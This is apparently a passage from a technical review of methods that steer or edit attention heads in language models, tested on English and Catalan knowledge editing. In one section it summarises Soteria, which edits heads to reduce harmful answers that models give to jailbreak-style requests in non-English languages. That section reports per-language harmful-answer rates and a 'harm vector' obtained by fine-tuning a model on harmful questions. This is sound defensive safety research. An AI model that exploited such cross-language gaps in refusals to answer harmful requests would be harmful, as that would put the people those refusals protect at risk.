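ã⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ (z⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ + ω⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾) W_O⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ = a⁽ˡ⁾ + b⁽ˡ⁾, where b⁽ˡ⁾ = Σ ω⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾ W_O⁽ˡ'ʰ⁾

The vector b⁽ˡ⁾ depends only on learned corrections and fixed weights, so it is the same for Toko Yasuda and the Eiffel Tower, and for English and Catalan. If several corrected heads are in one layer, their corrections combine into a single vector. MEMAT with 16 heads therefore adds at most 16 fixed vectors, known as biases, to the residual stream.

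A bias cannot supply a different answer for each subject. Suppose that one edit changes Toko Yasuda's instrument from guitar to piano and another changes a pianist's instrument from piano to guitar. The bias directly changes the difference between the scores of "piano" and "guitar" by

⟨u_piano − u_guitar, b⟩ / s

where u_piano and u_guitar are the output vectors of the two words and s is the divisor from layer normalisation. This has the same sign for both musicians, so it helps one edit and harms the other. In the last layer, a correction could do little else, because only normalisation and the output matrix come after it.

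In earlier layers, the same bias can have different effects on different prompts. The clearest route is through attention. To decide how much to attend to an earlier token *j*, a later head compares a query vector, which it computes from the residual stream x at the last token, with a key vector from the stream xⱼ at token *j*. Leaving out normalisation and the encoding of word positions, the comparison after the correction is

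⟨(x + b) W_Q, xⱼ W_K⟩ = ⟨x W_Q, xⱼ W_K⟩ + ⟨b W_Q, xⱼ W_K⟩

The matrices W_Q and W_K produce the query and the key. The last term is the effect of the bias, and it varies with what is at token *j*. If it is largest at the last token of a subject's name, later heads will attend more to names. Suppose a head gives 20% of its attention to "Yasuda". If the correction raises that token's score by 1 and leaves the others unchanged, the share rises to about 40%. The bias doesn't need to contain the new answer, because the head copies more of whatever MEMIT placed at that token, which is "piano" for Toko Yasuda and "Rome" for the Eiffel Tower.

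A correction can also act through the MLPs. Each MLP neuron responds according to a weighted sum of its inputs, so a bias can bring some neurons closer to responding strongly, though whether they do still depends on the prompt. In Aguila-7B, each layer's MLP runs in parallel with the attention and does not receive the attention's output, so a correction first affects other computations in the next layer.

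Adding a small bias b changes the margin D between the new and old objects by about ⟨b, g⟩, where g is the gradient of D with respect to the residual stream. Since each fact has its own gradient, the same bias can help most facts only if their gradients have a direction in common, as they would if many edits failed because the last token attended too little to the subject.

Besides better access to the edited facts, training could learn a bias against words such as "Japanese" and "former", which can also follow the prompt "Toko Yasuda, the". This bias would make both instruments, "piano" and "guitar", more likely. If "piano" rose from 30% to 45% and "guitar" from 10% to 15%, the prediction term would fall and the gap between their probabilities would grow from 20 to 30 points. But "piano" would still be three times as likely as "guitar", so the model would favour the edited fact no more strongly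 than before. A loss based on the margin between the two words' scores would not reward this change.

Corrections that Tamayo and colleagues trained on one set of facts also helped with another, which memorising the first set could not explain. They conclude that the corrections improve the model's use of knowledge it already has. In principle, the 1,024 values could also hold some information about particular facts, since later layers can respond to the same bias differently for each subject.

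*Bridge Routing Heads* offers a different kind of support for this account, attributing some failures in the target language to heads that have too little influence on the answer rather than to missing knowledge. The evidence is the average effect of switching off groups of heads, so it does not show that each head in a group has the same role. Still, if a useful head is merely too weak, a fixed vector could help by making later heads respond more strongly.

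### Using an average instead of training

Inference-Time Intervention, the method behind MEMAT's ranking, computes its corrections without training. For each selected head, Li and colleagues subtracted the average output on false answers from the average on true ones, then added a multiple of the difference to the head's output. This correction requires no gradients and has only one strength to tune.

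Tamayo and colleagues tested a simpler version on edited facts. They inserted 1,000 facts in Catalan, selected heads in English, and averaged each head's output over the sentences that ended in the new object. Instead of the trained correction, they added this average multiplied by a strength α. The trained corrections worked better, though the researchers warn of "high statistical uncertainty".

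As they describe it, their version leaves out the subtraction. Let m₁ be a head's average output for sentences with the new object and m₀ its average for sentences with the old one. Then

m₁ = (m₁ + m₀) / 2 + (m₁ − m₀) / 2

The first part is common to both kinds of sentence and includes whatever the head does for any English sentence that ends in a noun. It may be much larger than the second part, which separates new from old, so adding m₁ could mostly strengthen behaviour unrelated to the edit.

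The averages also come from one token too late, after the object has appeared. Training avoids both problems because it optimizes a vector directly to improve the prediction. The experiment is a good reason to prefer trained corrections to this particular average, but it is weaker evidence about Li and colleagues' difference of averages. Lu and colleagues' translation vector, also built by subtraction, did improve recall across languages.

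### Turning heads up or down

A gate is another simple way to change a head. It multiplies the head's output by a number g, which is 1 in the normal model, above 1 to strengthen the head, and 0 to switch it off. This changes the head's contribution by

(g − 1) z W_O

This change depends on z, and therefore on the prompt, unlike MEMAT's bias. Doubling the output of a head that copies the edited fact would add more support for "Rome" when the subject is the Eiffel Tower and for "piano" when it is Toko Yasuda. But a gate can only change the strength of what a head already does, so if the head copies "Paris", doubling its output makes the failure worse.

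Liu and colleagues used their LAHIS scores to identify heads as important for particular languages, then applied gates to those heads in three experiments. In the first, they gave a model two conflicting statements and asked about them in English. For example, they might state in Chinese that Alice is a scientist and then in Hindi that she is a teacher. The model initially answered "teacher". When they strengthened the Chinese heads or switched off the Hindi ones, it answered "scientist".

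Liu and colleagues repeated this with other jobs and pairs of languages, using 450 to 720 prompts per language in three models. Without the gates, the models followed the second statement more often than the first, perhaps because it was closer to the question. The gates raised the share of answers that followed the first statement by about 10 percentage points and lowered the share that followed the second by about 12. These figures are probably somewhat too high, since they tried gate values of 0, 2, 3 and 5 and reported whichever had the strongest effect. They compared the results with the unmodified model, not with gates on random heads.

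The second experiment dealt with answers in the wrong language. Mistral-7B often summarised news articles in English even when both the article and the instructions were in another language. Liu and colleagues switched off the 5% of its heads most important for English when the article was in Spanish or Vietnamese, and the top 1% when it was in Hindi, Japanese or Thai. They tested 100 articles in each language.

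| Language | Summaries in the right language, before | After | Quality score, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 67% | 100% | 57.4 | 71.7 |
| Vietnamese | 35% | 100% | 50.2 | 80.3 |
| Hindi | 74% | 100% | 70.2 | 85.6 |
| Japanese | 99% | 100% | 81.5 | 81.5 |
| Thai | 78% | 100% | 59.0 | 69.1 |

The quality score measures similarity to a reference summary in the target language, so an English summary scores badly however accurate it is. Japanese best shows how the gates affect content, because nearly all its summaries were already in Japanese. Its score did not change, which suggests that the gates corrected the language without making the summaries better or worse.

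Switching off English heads is the kind of repair an edited model needs when it answers a Catalan question with "Rome" instead of *Roma*. But it also makes the model worse at English, so the repair would have to be temporary. The software would need to detect the language of each question and set the gates accordingly.

In the third experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the gates instead of setting them by hand. They used XQuAD, a benchmark of questions about short passages in several languages. For each language, they selected the 2% of heads with the highest LAHIS scores and learned one gate per head, 14 to 20 in all. Training on 200 questions took about 30 seconds. They then tested the model on 800 other questions and repeated the procedure with the same number of randomly chosen heads. The table shows each model's accuracy averaged over five languages.

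| Model | No gates | Trained gates on random heads | Trained gates on selected heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aya-23-8B | 55.28% | 56.15% | 61.10% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.98% | 33.68% | 36.78% |
| Mistral-7B | 22.53% | 25.15% | 29.03% |

Correcting the selected heads worked better than correcting random ones in all 15 combinations of model and language, which is very unlikely to happen by chance. Some of the differences are too small to mean much alone. In Vietnamese, Llama scored 39.00% with the selected heads and 38.25% with random ones, a difference well within the error for 800 questions.

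LAHIS includes a comparison with random heads, which MEMAT lacks. This comparison shows that the choice of heads can matter even when training sets the strength of the intervention. It does not show that MEMAT's probes choose well, because LAHIS ranks heads by their estimated contribution instead. LAHIS also trains only one number per head, the gate, so training can do little with an unsuitable head. MEMAT trains 64 numbers per head and might do better. Random heads still accounted for about two fifths of the improvement in Mistral.

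The XQuAD passages also contain the answers, so the gates may have helped the models read the passages or follow the task format. Neither ability would help with a fact stored only in the weights.

### Soteria: editing heads to reduce harmful answers

A model trained to refuse harmful requests in English may still answer them in other languages. In *Soteria*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues (2025) tried to reduce such answers by editing attention heads in four models, across twelve languages. Like MEMAT, their method selects heads for a language and changes only those, but it selects and changes them differently.

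To select the heads, they translated five simple tasks into each language. These were classifying news stories, judging the sentiment of film reviews, giving antonyms, and naming countries' capitals and currencies. They then scored each head by activation patching:

1. Give the model a prompt with several solved examples and a new question, and record the head's output. Average it over many prompts for the same task.
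2. Shuffle the answers in the examples, so that they no longer show how to do the task.
3. Run the model on the shuffled prompt, but replace the head's output with the average from the first step.
4. Measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

A head with a high score helps the model do ordinary tasks in that language. The procedure does not test whether the head contributes to harmful answers.

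To find what to remove, Banerjee and colleagues trained a copy of the model to answer harmful questions, then subtracted the original weights from the copy's. The difference is a "harm vector" with one entry for every weight in the model. They kept only the entries for the output matrices W_O of the selected heads and subtracted a multiple of these from the original model. If H is the part of the harm vector that belongs to one head, that head now contributes

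z (W_O − λH) = z W_O − λ z H

where λ is a fixed strength. The change depends on z, so it varies with the prompt, as with a gate. It can also change the direction of what the head writes, which a gate cannot. But it takes far more values than MEMAT. Banerjee and colleagues edited half of all the heads, and in an 8-billion-parameter model this means about 268 million weights, or roughly 3% of the total.

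The table shows the percentage of harmful requests to which Llama 3.1 8B gave a harmful answer, as judged by GPT-4o. XSafety and MultiJail are sets of such requests. "Own heads" means the method selected heads separately for each language, and "shared heads" means it used one set for all twelve.

| Language | XSafety, original | XSafety, own heads | XSafety, shared heads | MultiJail, original | MultiJail, shared heads |
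|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 12 | 5 | 6 | 43 | 26 |
| Chinese | 14 | 7 | 11 | 51 | 20 |
| German | 12 | 3 | 7 | 36 | 19 |
| French | 9 | 3 | 4 | 41 | 10 |
| Spanish | 8 | 1 | 3 | 37 | 20 |
| Bulgarian | 17 | 8 | 9 | 39 | 20 |
| Hindi | 12 | 5 | 7 | 54 | 22 |
| Thai | 11 | 5 | 7 | 49 | 34 |
| Arabic | 9 | 6 | 4 | 32 | 23 |
| Bengali | 13 | 8 | 12 | 34 | 32 |
| Telugu | 11 | 7 | 5 | 30 | 16 |
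| Tamil | 13 | 8 | 8 | 52 | 22 |

Harmful answers became less common in every language, but by very different amounts. On MultiJail, the rate in French fell by three quarters, while in Bengali it hardly changed. According to the paper's text, the original rates in Bengali, Telugu and Tamil often exceeded 60% on MultiJail, but the highest rate in its table is 52%. Across all four models on XSafety, selecting heads separately for each language lowered the rate in 44 of 48 cases, left it unchanged in three, and raised it in one, Arabic in Mistral.

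Selecting separate heads for each language had only a modest advantage over using shared heads. Averaged over the twelve languages, Llama's rate on XSafety was 11.8% originally, 5.5% with each language's own heads and 6.9% with the shared ones. Separate selection was also slightly better in Mistral and Phi 3.5, but slightly worse in Qwen2.

With shared heads, Phi 3.5 became less safe in Arabic, Thai, Bulgarian, Bengali and Telugu on XThreatBench, a third set of requests that the researchers wrote themselves. The rate of unsafe responses rose only slightly in most of these languages, but in Thai it rose from 5% to 16%. With 250 requests per language, a change that large is unlikely to be due to chance.

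Two other results help show how much the choice of heads matters. Banerjee and colleagues compared their method, Soteria, with TIES, which they used to subtract the largest 3% of the harm vector's entries anywhere in the model. For Llama on MultiJail, in the languages with the most training data, the rate was 30% to 35% with TIES and 15% to 20% with Soteria, so the attention output matrices seem to be a good place for this kind of edit. But the results were worse when the researchers edited only 25% of the heads instead of 50%, which suggests that the relevant behaviour is not confined to a small set. They don't report editing a random half of the heads, so the benefit could come largely from editing many output matrices rather than selecting the right heads.

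The edits had almost no effect on general ability. Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 73 to 72.9, and the other models' scores also changed by at most 0.1 points.

Edits that work in one model may not work in another. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) found that editing the heads that seemed responsible for refusals had no effect in a different multilingual model, although most of that model's outputs stopped before reaching a decision.

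### Steering attention for one fact at a time

MEMAT's corrections are always on and the same for every fact. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (Cao, Wang and Schütze, 2026) describes MEGA, an English-only method without these limits. MEGA learns a separate intervention for each fact and uses it only when the prompt seems to be about that fact.

They began by asking where an edit takes effect. They edited GPT2-XL and LLaMA2-7B with four methods, including ROME and MEMIT, and measured how much each layer's attention and MLP contributed to the new and old objects. The contribution of a component with output c to a word y is

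C(y) = log p(y | h + c) − log p(y | h)

where h is the residual stream just before the component adds its output. To get the probabilities, they applied the final normalisation and output matrix directly to the stream, as in the logit lens. They then compared these contributions before and after editing, using about 50 successful and 50 failed edits per method.

In successful edits, most of the increased support for the new object came from attention in the middle and later layers. Attention and MLPs both reduced support for the old object. As the earlier account of recall would predict, this held even for MEMIT, which changes only MLPs. The measurements cover whole layers, so they do not identify individual heads. Like direct logit attribution, they also leave out what later layers do with a component's output.

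MEGA intervenes in the layers that this analysis picks out. For each fact, it records internal vectors on two sets of prompts, one that leads to the old answer and one that leads to the new. It then learns a map that moves vectors of the first kind towards the second:

m(h) = A h + b

To make this more stable, MEGA first reduces the vectors to the 512 dimensions along which they vary most. The matrix A makes the change depend on the current input. A correction like MEMAT's is the special case in which A leaves h unchanged and the map only adds b. MEGA does not change the model's weights. A scope detector compares each new prompt with prompts about the edited fact and applies the map only if they are close enough.

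Cao and colleagues tested the method on 120 CounterFact edits, one at a time. They varied the layers and compared four targets: the attention output alone, the residual stream just after attention, the MLP output, and a residual-only version. The table shows how often GPT2-XL, which has 48 layers numbered from 0, gave the new object. The table omits the residual-only version, whose results were close to those for the residual stream after attention.

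| Layers | Attention output | Residual stream after attention | MLP output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–16 | 0.8% | 1.7% | 0.8% |
| 0–25 | 18.3% | 21.7% | 0.8% |
| 15–40 | 98.3% | 99.2% | 3.3% |
| 20–36 | 85.8% | 98.3% | 2.5% |
| 22–47 | 89.2% | 99.2% | 4.2% |
| 31–47 | 22.5% | 100.0% | 1.7% |

The attention output column is the most informative for MEMAT. Steering attention works very well in the middle layers and badly in the earliest and latest ones, so the depth of the selected heads could matter a great deal. MEMAT does not restrict depth, so a head in an unsuitable layer can enter its top 16 if its probe is accurate enough.

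Steering the residual stream works even in the last 17 layers, but this is weaker evidence about attention. By then, the intervention can write the new answer into the stream almost directly, regardless of what the attention heads have retrieved. Cao and colleagues still chose this version for MEGA because it most directly reflects their finding that attention supports the new object and passes that support on through the residual stream.

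With MEGA, LLaMA2-7B gave the new object for 99% of the original prompts and 91% of the paraphrases, compared with 100% and 83% with MEMIT. MEGA preserved slightly fewer unrelated facts, 89% compared with 94%. The two methods differed most when a prompt challenged the edited answer and asked the model to think again. The model kept the new object in 100% of these cases with MEGA and 12% with MEMIT. Cao and colleagues appear to have chosen the best layers using the same 120 edits, so MEGA's scores may be slightly too high.

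MEGA did less well on Popular, a dataset that tests the consequences of changing facts about well-known subjects. If an edit gives the musician Prince a new sibling, for example, the model should also change its answer about the profession of Prince's sibling but not its answer about Prince's mother. In LLaMA2-7B, MEGA's average score was 0.42, below MEMIT's 0.48 and ROME's 0.50. MEGA preserved other facts about the same subject only 33% of the time, compared with 41% for MEMIT and 53% for ROME. The scope detector may be part of the cause, because a question about Prince's mother closely resembles one about Prince's sibling.

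MEGA also cannot yet replace MEMAT for large sets of edits. It would need a separate map for each fact, and Cao and colleagues tested only one edit at a time. For MEGA to work across languages, the detector would have to match a Catalan question to a fact edited in English, and a map learned from English prompts would have to work on the model's vectors for Catalan prompts.

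## Results in English and Catalan

Tamayo and colleagues tested MEMAT by inserting 1,000 facts at a time into Aguila-7B, in either English or Catalan, then prompting the edited model in both languages.

### The test set

The facts come from CounterFact, which contains some awkward and inaccurate sentences. Tamayo and colleagues removed these by following the procedure in *Polyglot or Not?* (Schott, Furman and Bhat, 2023), a study of language models' factual knowledge in 20 languages. This left 11,550 facts in English. A machine translation model produced the Catalan versions, and an alignment tool found the object in each translated sentence. The object has to come last, because the model must predict it from the words before it. After discarding translations that broke this rule, and with some human supervision, the researchers had 11,229 facts in both languages.

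Splitting each Catalan record in two, as with Toko Yasuda's, also keeps gendered articles from giving away answers about people. For example, "The CTO of OpenAI is" becomes "El CTO d'OpenAI és", whose masculine article favours men even when the right answer is Mira Murati.

Each fact has three kinds of prompt:

| Kind | Prompts per fact | Catalan example | Desired answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | 1 | "Toko Yasuda, el" | *piano* |
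| Paraphrase | 2 | "La densitat de població era . Toko Yasuda toca el" | *piano* |
| Neighbourhood | 10 | "John Lennon toca la" | *guitarra* |

MEMIT makes the edit with the efficacy prompt. The paraphrases are rewordings of that prompt with unrelated text in front, here the start of a sentence about population density. The neighbourhood prompts are about other subjects for which the old object is correct, so an edit to Toko Yasuda should not change those answers.

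### Three ways to score an answer

For every prompt, one object is the desired answer and the other is its rival. On efficacy and paraphrase prompts, the new object is the desired answer. On neighbourhood prompts, it is the old one. The three metrics are:

- success = share of prompts for which P(desired) > P(rival)
- magnitude = average of P(desired) − P(rival)
- accuracy = share of prompts for which the desired object is the most probable of all tokens

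Suppose an edited model continues "Toko Yasuda, the" with "piano" 35% of the time, "guitar" 10% and "former" 40%. The edit counts as a success because "piano" is more likely than "guitar", and its magnitude is the difference, 25 percentage points. But it fails on accuracy because "former" ranks first. Now suppose a correction moves 25 points from "former" to "piano". The edit still counts as a success, its magnitude doubles to 50 points, and it now passes on accuracy too.

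Tamayo and colleagues emphasise magnitude because high success with low magnitude may mean the model has low confidence in the new fact. Schott and colleagues prefer to compare a true object with a false one, as the success metric does, because tests based on the top-ranked word are unreliable when a prompt has several good answers. For example, "Elvis Presley, the" could continue with "singer" as easily as with "guitar". The unedited Aguila-7B ranks the right object first for only 9.8% of the English neighbourhood prompts, but ranks it above the false one for 73.9%. The success metric has a similar weakness, because the object treated as false may also be true. John Lennon also played the piano, so a model that ranks "piano" higher for him is not wrong.

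Magnitudes in English and Catalan are not quite comparable. In English, both objects follow the same prompt, so their probabilities can sum to at most 100%. In Catalan, *piano* follows "el" and *guitarra* follows "la", so the model could give each word 80% after its own article. Comparing methods within one test language is therefore safer.

### The scores

The tables below give the English score first in each cell and the Catalan score second. L2 is the language for ranking the heads and training their corrections, and all MEMAT scores are for 16 heads. When the facts went in through Catalan, the results were:

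| Measure | Unedited | PMET | MEMIT | MEMAT, L2 Catalan | MEMAT, L2 English |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy success | 26.5 / 25.5 | 80.4 / 95.6 | 88.8 / 97.4 | 90.3 / 97.8 | 90.7 / 97.6 |
| Paraphrase success | 30.4 / 31.6 | 72.5 / 81.3 | 84.0 / 88.3 | 86.2 / 89.6 | 87.0 / 89.8 |
| Neighbourhood success | 73.9 / 72.2 | 73.9 / 74.3 | 71.8 / 70.5 | 72.7 / 71.8 | 73.4 / 72.4 |
| Efficacy magnitude | −6.7 / −7.4 | 25.3 / 62.9 | 31.9 / 67.0 | 39.0 / 72.8 | 43.8 / 73.3 |
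| Paraphrase magnitude | −5.5 / −6.2 | 23.2 / 31.9 | 22.2 / 40.4 | 27.8 / 47.9 | 32.2 / 50.3 |
| Neighbourhood magnitude | 7.6 / 8.3 | 7.6 / 8.6 | 6.6 / 7.3 | 8.3 / 9.1 | 9.7 / 9.7 |
| Efficacy accuracy | 0.3 / 0.8 | 41.7 / 83.8 | 45.2 / 82.6 | 51.6 / 84.3 | 57.6 / 84.6 |
| Paraphrase accuracy | 0.3 / 1.3 | 23.2 / 47.1 | 33.4 / 55.7 | 39.3 / 60.8 | 45.4 / 63.4 |
| Neighbourhood accuracy | 9.8 / 13.0 | 13.2 / 10.1 | 8.8 / 12.7 | 11.5 / 15.3 | 14.4 / 16.6 |

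With English as the insertion language, they were:

| Measure | PMET | MEMIT | MEMAT, L2 English | MEMAT, L2 Catalan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy success | 95.9 / 83.6 | 98.4 / 88.9 | 99.0 / 89.1 | 98.7 / 89.0 |
| Paraphrase success | 86.4 / 78.1 | 92.6 / 83.7 | 94.6 / 85.3 | 94.4 / 85.1 |
| Neighbourhood success | 74.0 / 74.3 | 71.8 / 71.2 | 72.8 / 72.5 | 72.4 / 72.8 |
| Efficacy magnitude | 68.3 / 38.7 | 61.5 / 40.9 | 72.0 / 49.1 | 67.6 / 49.3 |
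| Paraphrase magnitude | 36.0 / 29.4 | 38.5 / 31.8 | 50.0 / 40.2 | 46.5 / 39.8 |
| Neighbourhood magnitude | 8.8 / 7.9 | 6.8 / 7.7 | 9.5 / 10.0 | 8.8 / 10.3 |
| Efficacy accuracy | 87.8 / 55.0 | 78.8 / 57.7 | 84.8 / 62.9 | 83.2 / 64.2 |
| Paraphrase accuracy | 49.4 / 41.7 | 52.0 / 46.1 | 62.2 / 52.6 | 60.7 / 54.8 |
| Neighbourhood accuracy | 10.8 / 13.3 | 9.6 / 12.3 | 13.8 / 16.2 | 13.7 / 17.6 |

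MEMAT scores higher than MEMIT everywhere in both tables, including on the neighbourhood prompts, though some differences are negligible. The improvement varies by metric. With Catalan insertion, English efficacy magnitude rises from 31.9 to 39.0 points if L2 is Catalan and to 43.8 if it is English, while efficacy success rises only from 88.8% to 90.3% and 90.7%, respectively. So for most facts, the new object was already more probable than the old one before the corrections, which then widened the gap.

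In their abstract, Tamayo and colleagues report a "10% increase in magnitude metrics". This figure is in percentage points and is near the top of the range for efficacy and paraphrase prompts, where magnitude rose by 5.6 to 11.9 points, with an average of 8.3. On neighbourhood prompts, it rose by 1.7 to 3.1 points. Relative gains can be much larger than 10%. For example, English paraphrase magnitude after English insertion rose from 38.5 to 50.0, an increase of 30%. Success never rose by more than 3 points on any kind of prompt.

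### Where PMET does better

PMET (Precise Model Editing in a Transformer) is closely related to MEMIT, which sets a target for the whole residual stream but can change only the MLPs. Li, Li and colleagues (2023) argue in *PMET* that this makes the weight changes imprecise. Their method searches for two vectors at the subject's last token, one to add to the attention output and one to add to the MLP output. It then discards the attention vector and uses only the improved MLP output as the target for the new weights. On CounterFact, they reported an average gain of 3.3% over the best earlier editor on efficacy and paraphrase prompts.

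In Aguila-7B, PMET has lower efficacy and paraphrase success than MEMIT in both languages. But after English insertion, it ranks the new object first for 87.8% of English efficacy prompts, compared with 84.8% for MEMAT and 78.8% for MEMIT. On paraphrases, its rate drops to 49.4%, compared with 62.2% for MEMAT, so its edits depend more on the exact wording.

PMET also has the highest neighbourhood success of the three editors, and Tamayo and colleagues conclude that it is better at protecting unrelated facts. However, MEMAT scores higher than PMET on neighbourhood magnitude in both languages, whether facts are inserted in English or Catalan. The only exception is a tie in English when MEMAT inserts facts in English and ranks heads in Catalan.

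Two of PMET's results with Catalan insertion look like errors in the published table. Its English paraphrase magnitude and paraphrase accuracy are both 23.2, with the same confidence interval, but accuracy exceeds magnitude by at least 11 points for every other editor and language. Its neighbourhood accuracies, 13.2% in English and 10.1% in Catalan, may be swapped, since every other row has the higher figure in Catalan.

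PMET might also have done better with different settings. Tamayo and colleagues tried learning rates, which set the size of each step in the search for the vectors, from 0.1 to 10,000 and chose 10,000, the top of the range. *Context-Robust Knowledge Editing for Language Models* (2025) uses PMET with learning rates of 0.1 and 0.2 on other models. The best value can differ between models, but a gap this large raises doubts about whether Tamayo and colleagues found PMET's best settings. They also don't report adding head corrections to PMET, which would show whether one method can combine PMET's stronger English efficacy with MEMAT's better paraphrase scores.

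### Does it help to rank heads in the test language?

If heads matter differently in each language, ranking them and training their corrections in the test language should help. When facts are inserted in Catalan and tested in English, the magnitude is 43.8 with English as L2 and 39.0 with Catalan as L2, which seems to confirm this.

A second experiment gives the opposite result. Tamayo and colleagues trained corrections on one set of facts and saved the vectors and the head positions. They then took the original model, inserted a different set of facts with MEMIT and added the saved vectors. The efficacy magnitude was 38.5 for English and 42.2 for Catalan. The table gives the values for every combination.

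| Insertion language | Test language | Corrections | L2 English | L2 Catalan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catalan | English | Same facts | 43.8 | 39.0 |
| Catalan | English | Recycled | 38.5 | 42.2 |
| Catalan | Catalan | Same facts | 73.3 | 72.8 |
| Catalan | Catalan | Recycled | 70.6 | 74.8 |
| English | English | Same facts | 72.0 | 67.6 |
| English | English | Recycled | 71.0 | 67.5 |
| English | Catalan | Same facts | 49.1 | 49.3 |
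| English | Catalan | Recycled | 48.4 | 48.1 |

In the first two rows, each difference is well outside the 95% confidence intervals, which are about ±1.3 points, yet the two differences have opposite signs. The most likely reason is that the intervals leave out an important source of variation, the training of the corrections. Judging by their widths, each MEMAT score is probably based on about 3,000 facts, or three sets of 1,000. (The same calculation gives about 7,000 facts for MEMIT and 1,000 for PMET.) All the facts in a set share the same 16 corrections, so if training happens to find good ones, scores rise across the whole set. With so few sets, a difference of 4 or 5 points could come from luck in training.

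The Catalan scores support this reading. Whichever L2 was better for English prompts was also better for Catalan ones, though only slightly when that L2 was English. If the benefit came from matching the test language, it should have appeared in one language only.

Matching the languages helped consistently in one case. After English insertion, choosing English as L2 raised English magnitude by about 4 points with both kinds of correction. But every step in this case takes place in English, so nothing has to transfer between languages. For Catalan prompts after English insertion, the choice of L2 made almost no difference.

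None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the ranking, because L2 is the language of both the ranking and the training. Ranking the heads in English and training their corrections in Catalan, and then the reverse, would separate the effect of the ranking from that of the training.

### Inserting the facts in both languages

Tamayo and colleagues also inserted each fact in English and Catalan together. With MEMIT, they tried computing one weight change for both languages, and also computing a separate change for each language and adding the two. They then trained head corrections on top of the summed changes. English again comes first in each cell.

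| Measure | MEMIT, one shared change | MEMIT, two changes added | MEMAT, two changes added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficacy success | 93.4 / 92.2 | 98.3 / 97.1 | 99.0 / 97.6 |
| Efficacy magnitude | 36.7 / 28.3 | 54.5 / 59.7 | 68.0 / 70.0 |
| Paraphrase magnitude | 23.5 / 18.0 | 39.2 / 43.9 | 53.1 / 55.3 |
| Efficacy accuracy | 55.2 / 42.1 | 69.5 / 75.5 | 78.5 / 80.1 |
| Neighbourhood success | 67.4 / 67.8 | 65.4 / 65.1 | 67.2 / 66.6 |
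| Neighbourhood accuracy | 10.0 / 7.4 | 7.4 / 9.3 | 11.5 / 13.6 |

Adding separate changes for English and Catalan worked much better than computing a shared one. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, the same kind of addition reduced accuracy to zero with twelve languages, so its success here may depend on using only two.

After facts have been inserted in English, a second insertion with MEMIT raises Catalan efficacy accuracy from 57.7% to 75.5%, while MEMAT's head corrections raise it to 62.9% or 64.2%. But the second insertion lowers English accuracy from 78.8% to 69.5% and Catalan neighbourhood success from 71.2% to 65.1%. Head corrections slightly improve both measures and take far less computing time.

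The two remedies work well together. When the facts were present in both languages, the corrections raised magnitude on efficacy and paraphrase prompts by 10 to 14 points, more than they usually did when the facts were present in only one.

### Recycled corrections and larger sets of edits

Recycled corrections work almost as well as corrections trained on the inserted facts. Averaged over the eight combinations of insertion language, L2 and test language, the original corrections raised efficacy magnitude by 8.0 points and the recycled ones by 7.3. So very little of the gain can come from information about particular facts. One could train the corrections once for a model and reuse them for later edits.

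Tamayo and colleagues used this to test MEMAT on different numbers of edits. They trained corrections on 1,000 facts with Catalan as both L1 and L2, set those facts aside, and inserted between about 100 and 10,000 others in Catalan. The smallest of these sets had too few facts to train corrections on. MEMAT and MEMIT both got worse as the number of edits grew, but MEMAT stayed ahead on all the success and magnitude metrics in both languages.

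MEMIT changes the weights differently for every set of facts, so the corrections must rely on something the edited models share. This could be the way MEMIT stores new facts or something the original model already had.

### Better recall or more confident answers?

Tamayo and colleagues cite the recycled corrections and the better paraphrase scores as evidence that the corrections help the model use the facts MEMIT inserted. The corrections may instead push the model towards giving a definite factual answer to any prompt of this type, whether or not the fact was edited.

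The results on neighbourhood prompts support the second explanation. These prompts concern subjects such as John Lennon, whose facts the edits were not meant to change. After English insertion, MEMAT ranks the right object first for 13.8% of the English neighbourhood prompts, compared with 9.6% for MEMIT and 9.8% for the unedited model. In Catalan, the figures are 16.2%, 12.3% and 13.0%. Better use of the inserted facts cannot explain why the model answers these prompts more accurately than it did before editing.

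By contrast, neighbourhood success in English did not improve, at 73.9% before editing and 72.8% with MEMAT. The edited model gave the right answers for these subjects a higher probability, but it did not rank them above the rival answers more often.

The bias against words such as "former", described in the last section, could produce this pattern. In this invented example, it makes every instrument 1.5 times as likely relative to all other words:

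| Prompt | Desired object | Rival | Other words | Magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toko Yasuda, before | 60% | 10% | 30% | 50 points |
| Toko Yasuda, after | 66.7% | 11.1% | 22.2% | 55.6 points |
| John Lennon, before | 12% | 4% | 84% | 8 points |
| John Lennon, after | 16.7% | 5.6% | 77.8% | 11.1 points |

The order of the instruments stays the same for both musicians, so success does too. Magnitude grows by 11% for Toko Yasuda and 39% for John Lennon, because more probability could shift from other words in Lennon's case. The real scores in English after English insertion changed similarly, with magnitude growing by 17% on efficacy prompts and 40% on neighbourhood prompts.

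Such a push cannot be the whole explanation, because it would not change success in English. With Catalan insertion and English as L2, English paraphrase success rose from 84.0% to 87.0%, and neighbourhood success rose from 71.8% to 73.4%. Paraphrase success requires the model to prefer the new object to the old one, while neighbourhood success requires the opposite. A simple preference for new objects would have raised one and lowered the other, so the corrections must respond to the subject to some extent. A fixed vector can do this by changing what later heads attend to, as the last section explained.

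The corrections might also improve the recall of both edited and unedited facts. This would explain the higher neighbourhood accuracy, and MEMIT's damage to unrelated facts could have hidden an improvement in neighbourhood success. This claim is broader than the one about inserted facts, and the published scores do not distinguish it from a general push.

Recycled corrections cannot show which of these explanations is right, because they should work under all of them. The second set of facts has similar prompts to the first and the same kinds of relation. Schott and colleagues count only 31 kinds of relation in a dataset built partly from CounterFact, so 1,000 facts are probably enough to cover most of them. It would be more informative to train the corrections on some relations, such as instruments and birthplaces, and test them on others.

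### Controls that would separate the explanations

The simplest control is to add the saved corrections to the unedited Aguila-7B. This needs no further training, but Tamayo and colleagues do not report it. If the corrections only help the model use inserted facts, its answers should hardly change. If they push it towards factual answers in general, English neighbourhood accuracy should rise above 9.8%, and the model should assign a higher probability to "guitar" as Toko Yasuda's instrument.

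Better recall of all facts would have the same two effects. One could distinguish it from a general push by comparing "guitar" with "violin" and "trumpet" after "John Lennon plays the". Better recall should raise "guitar" relative to the other instruments, while a general push should raise all three by about the same factor.

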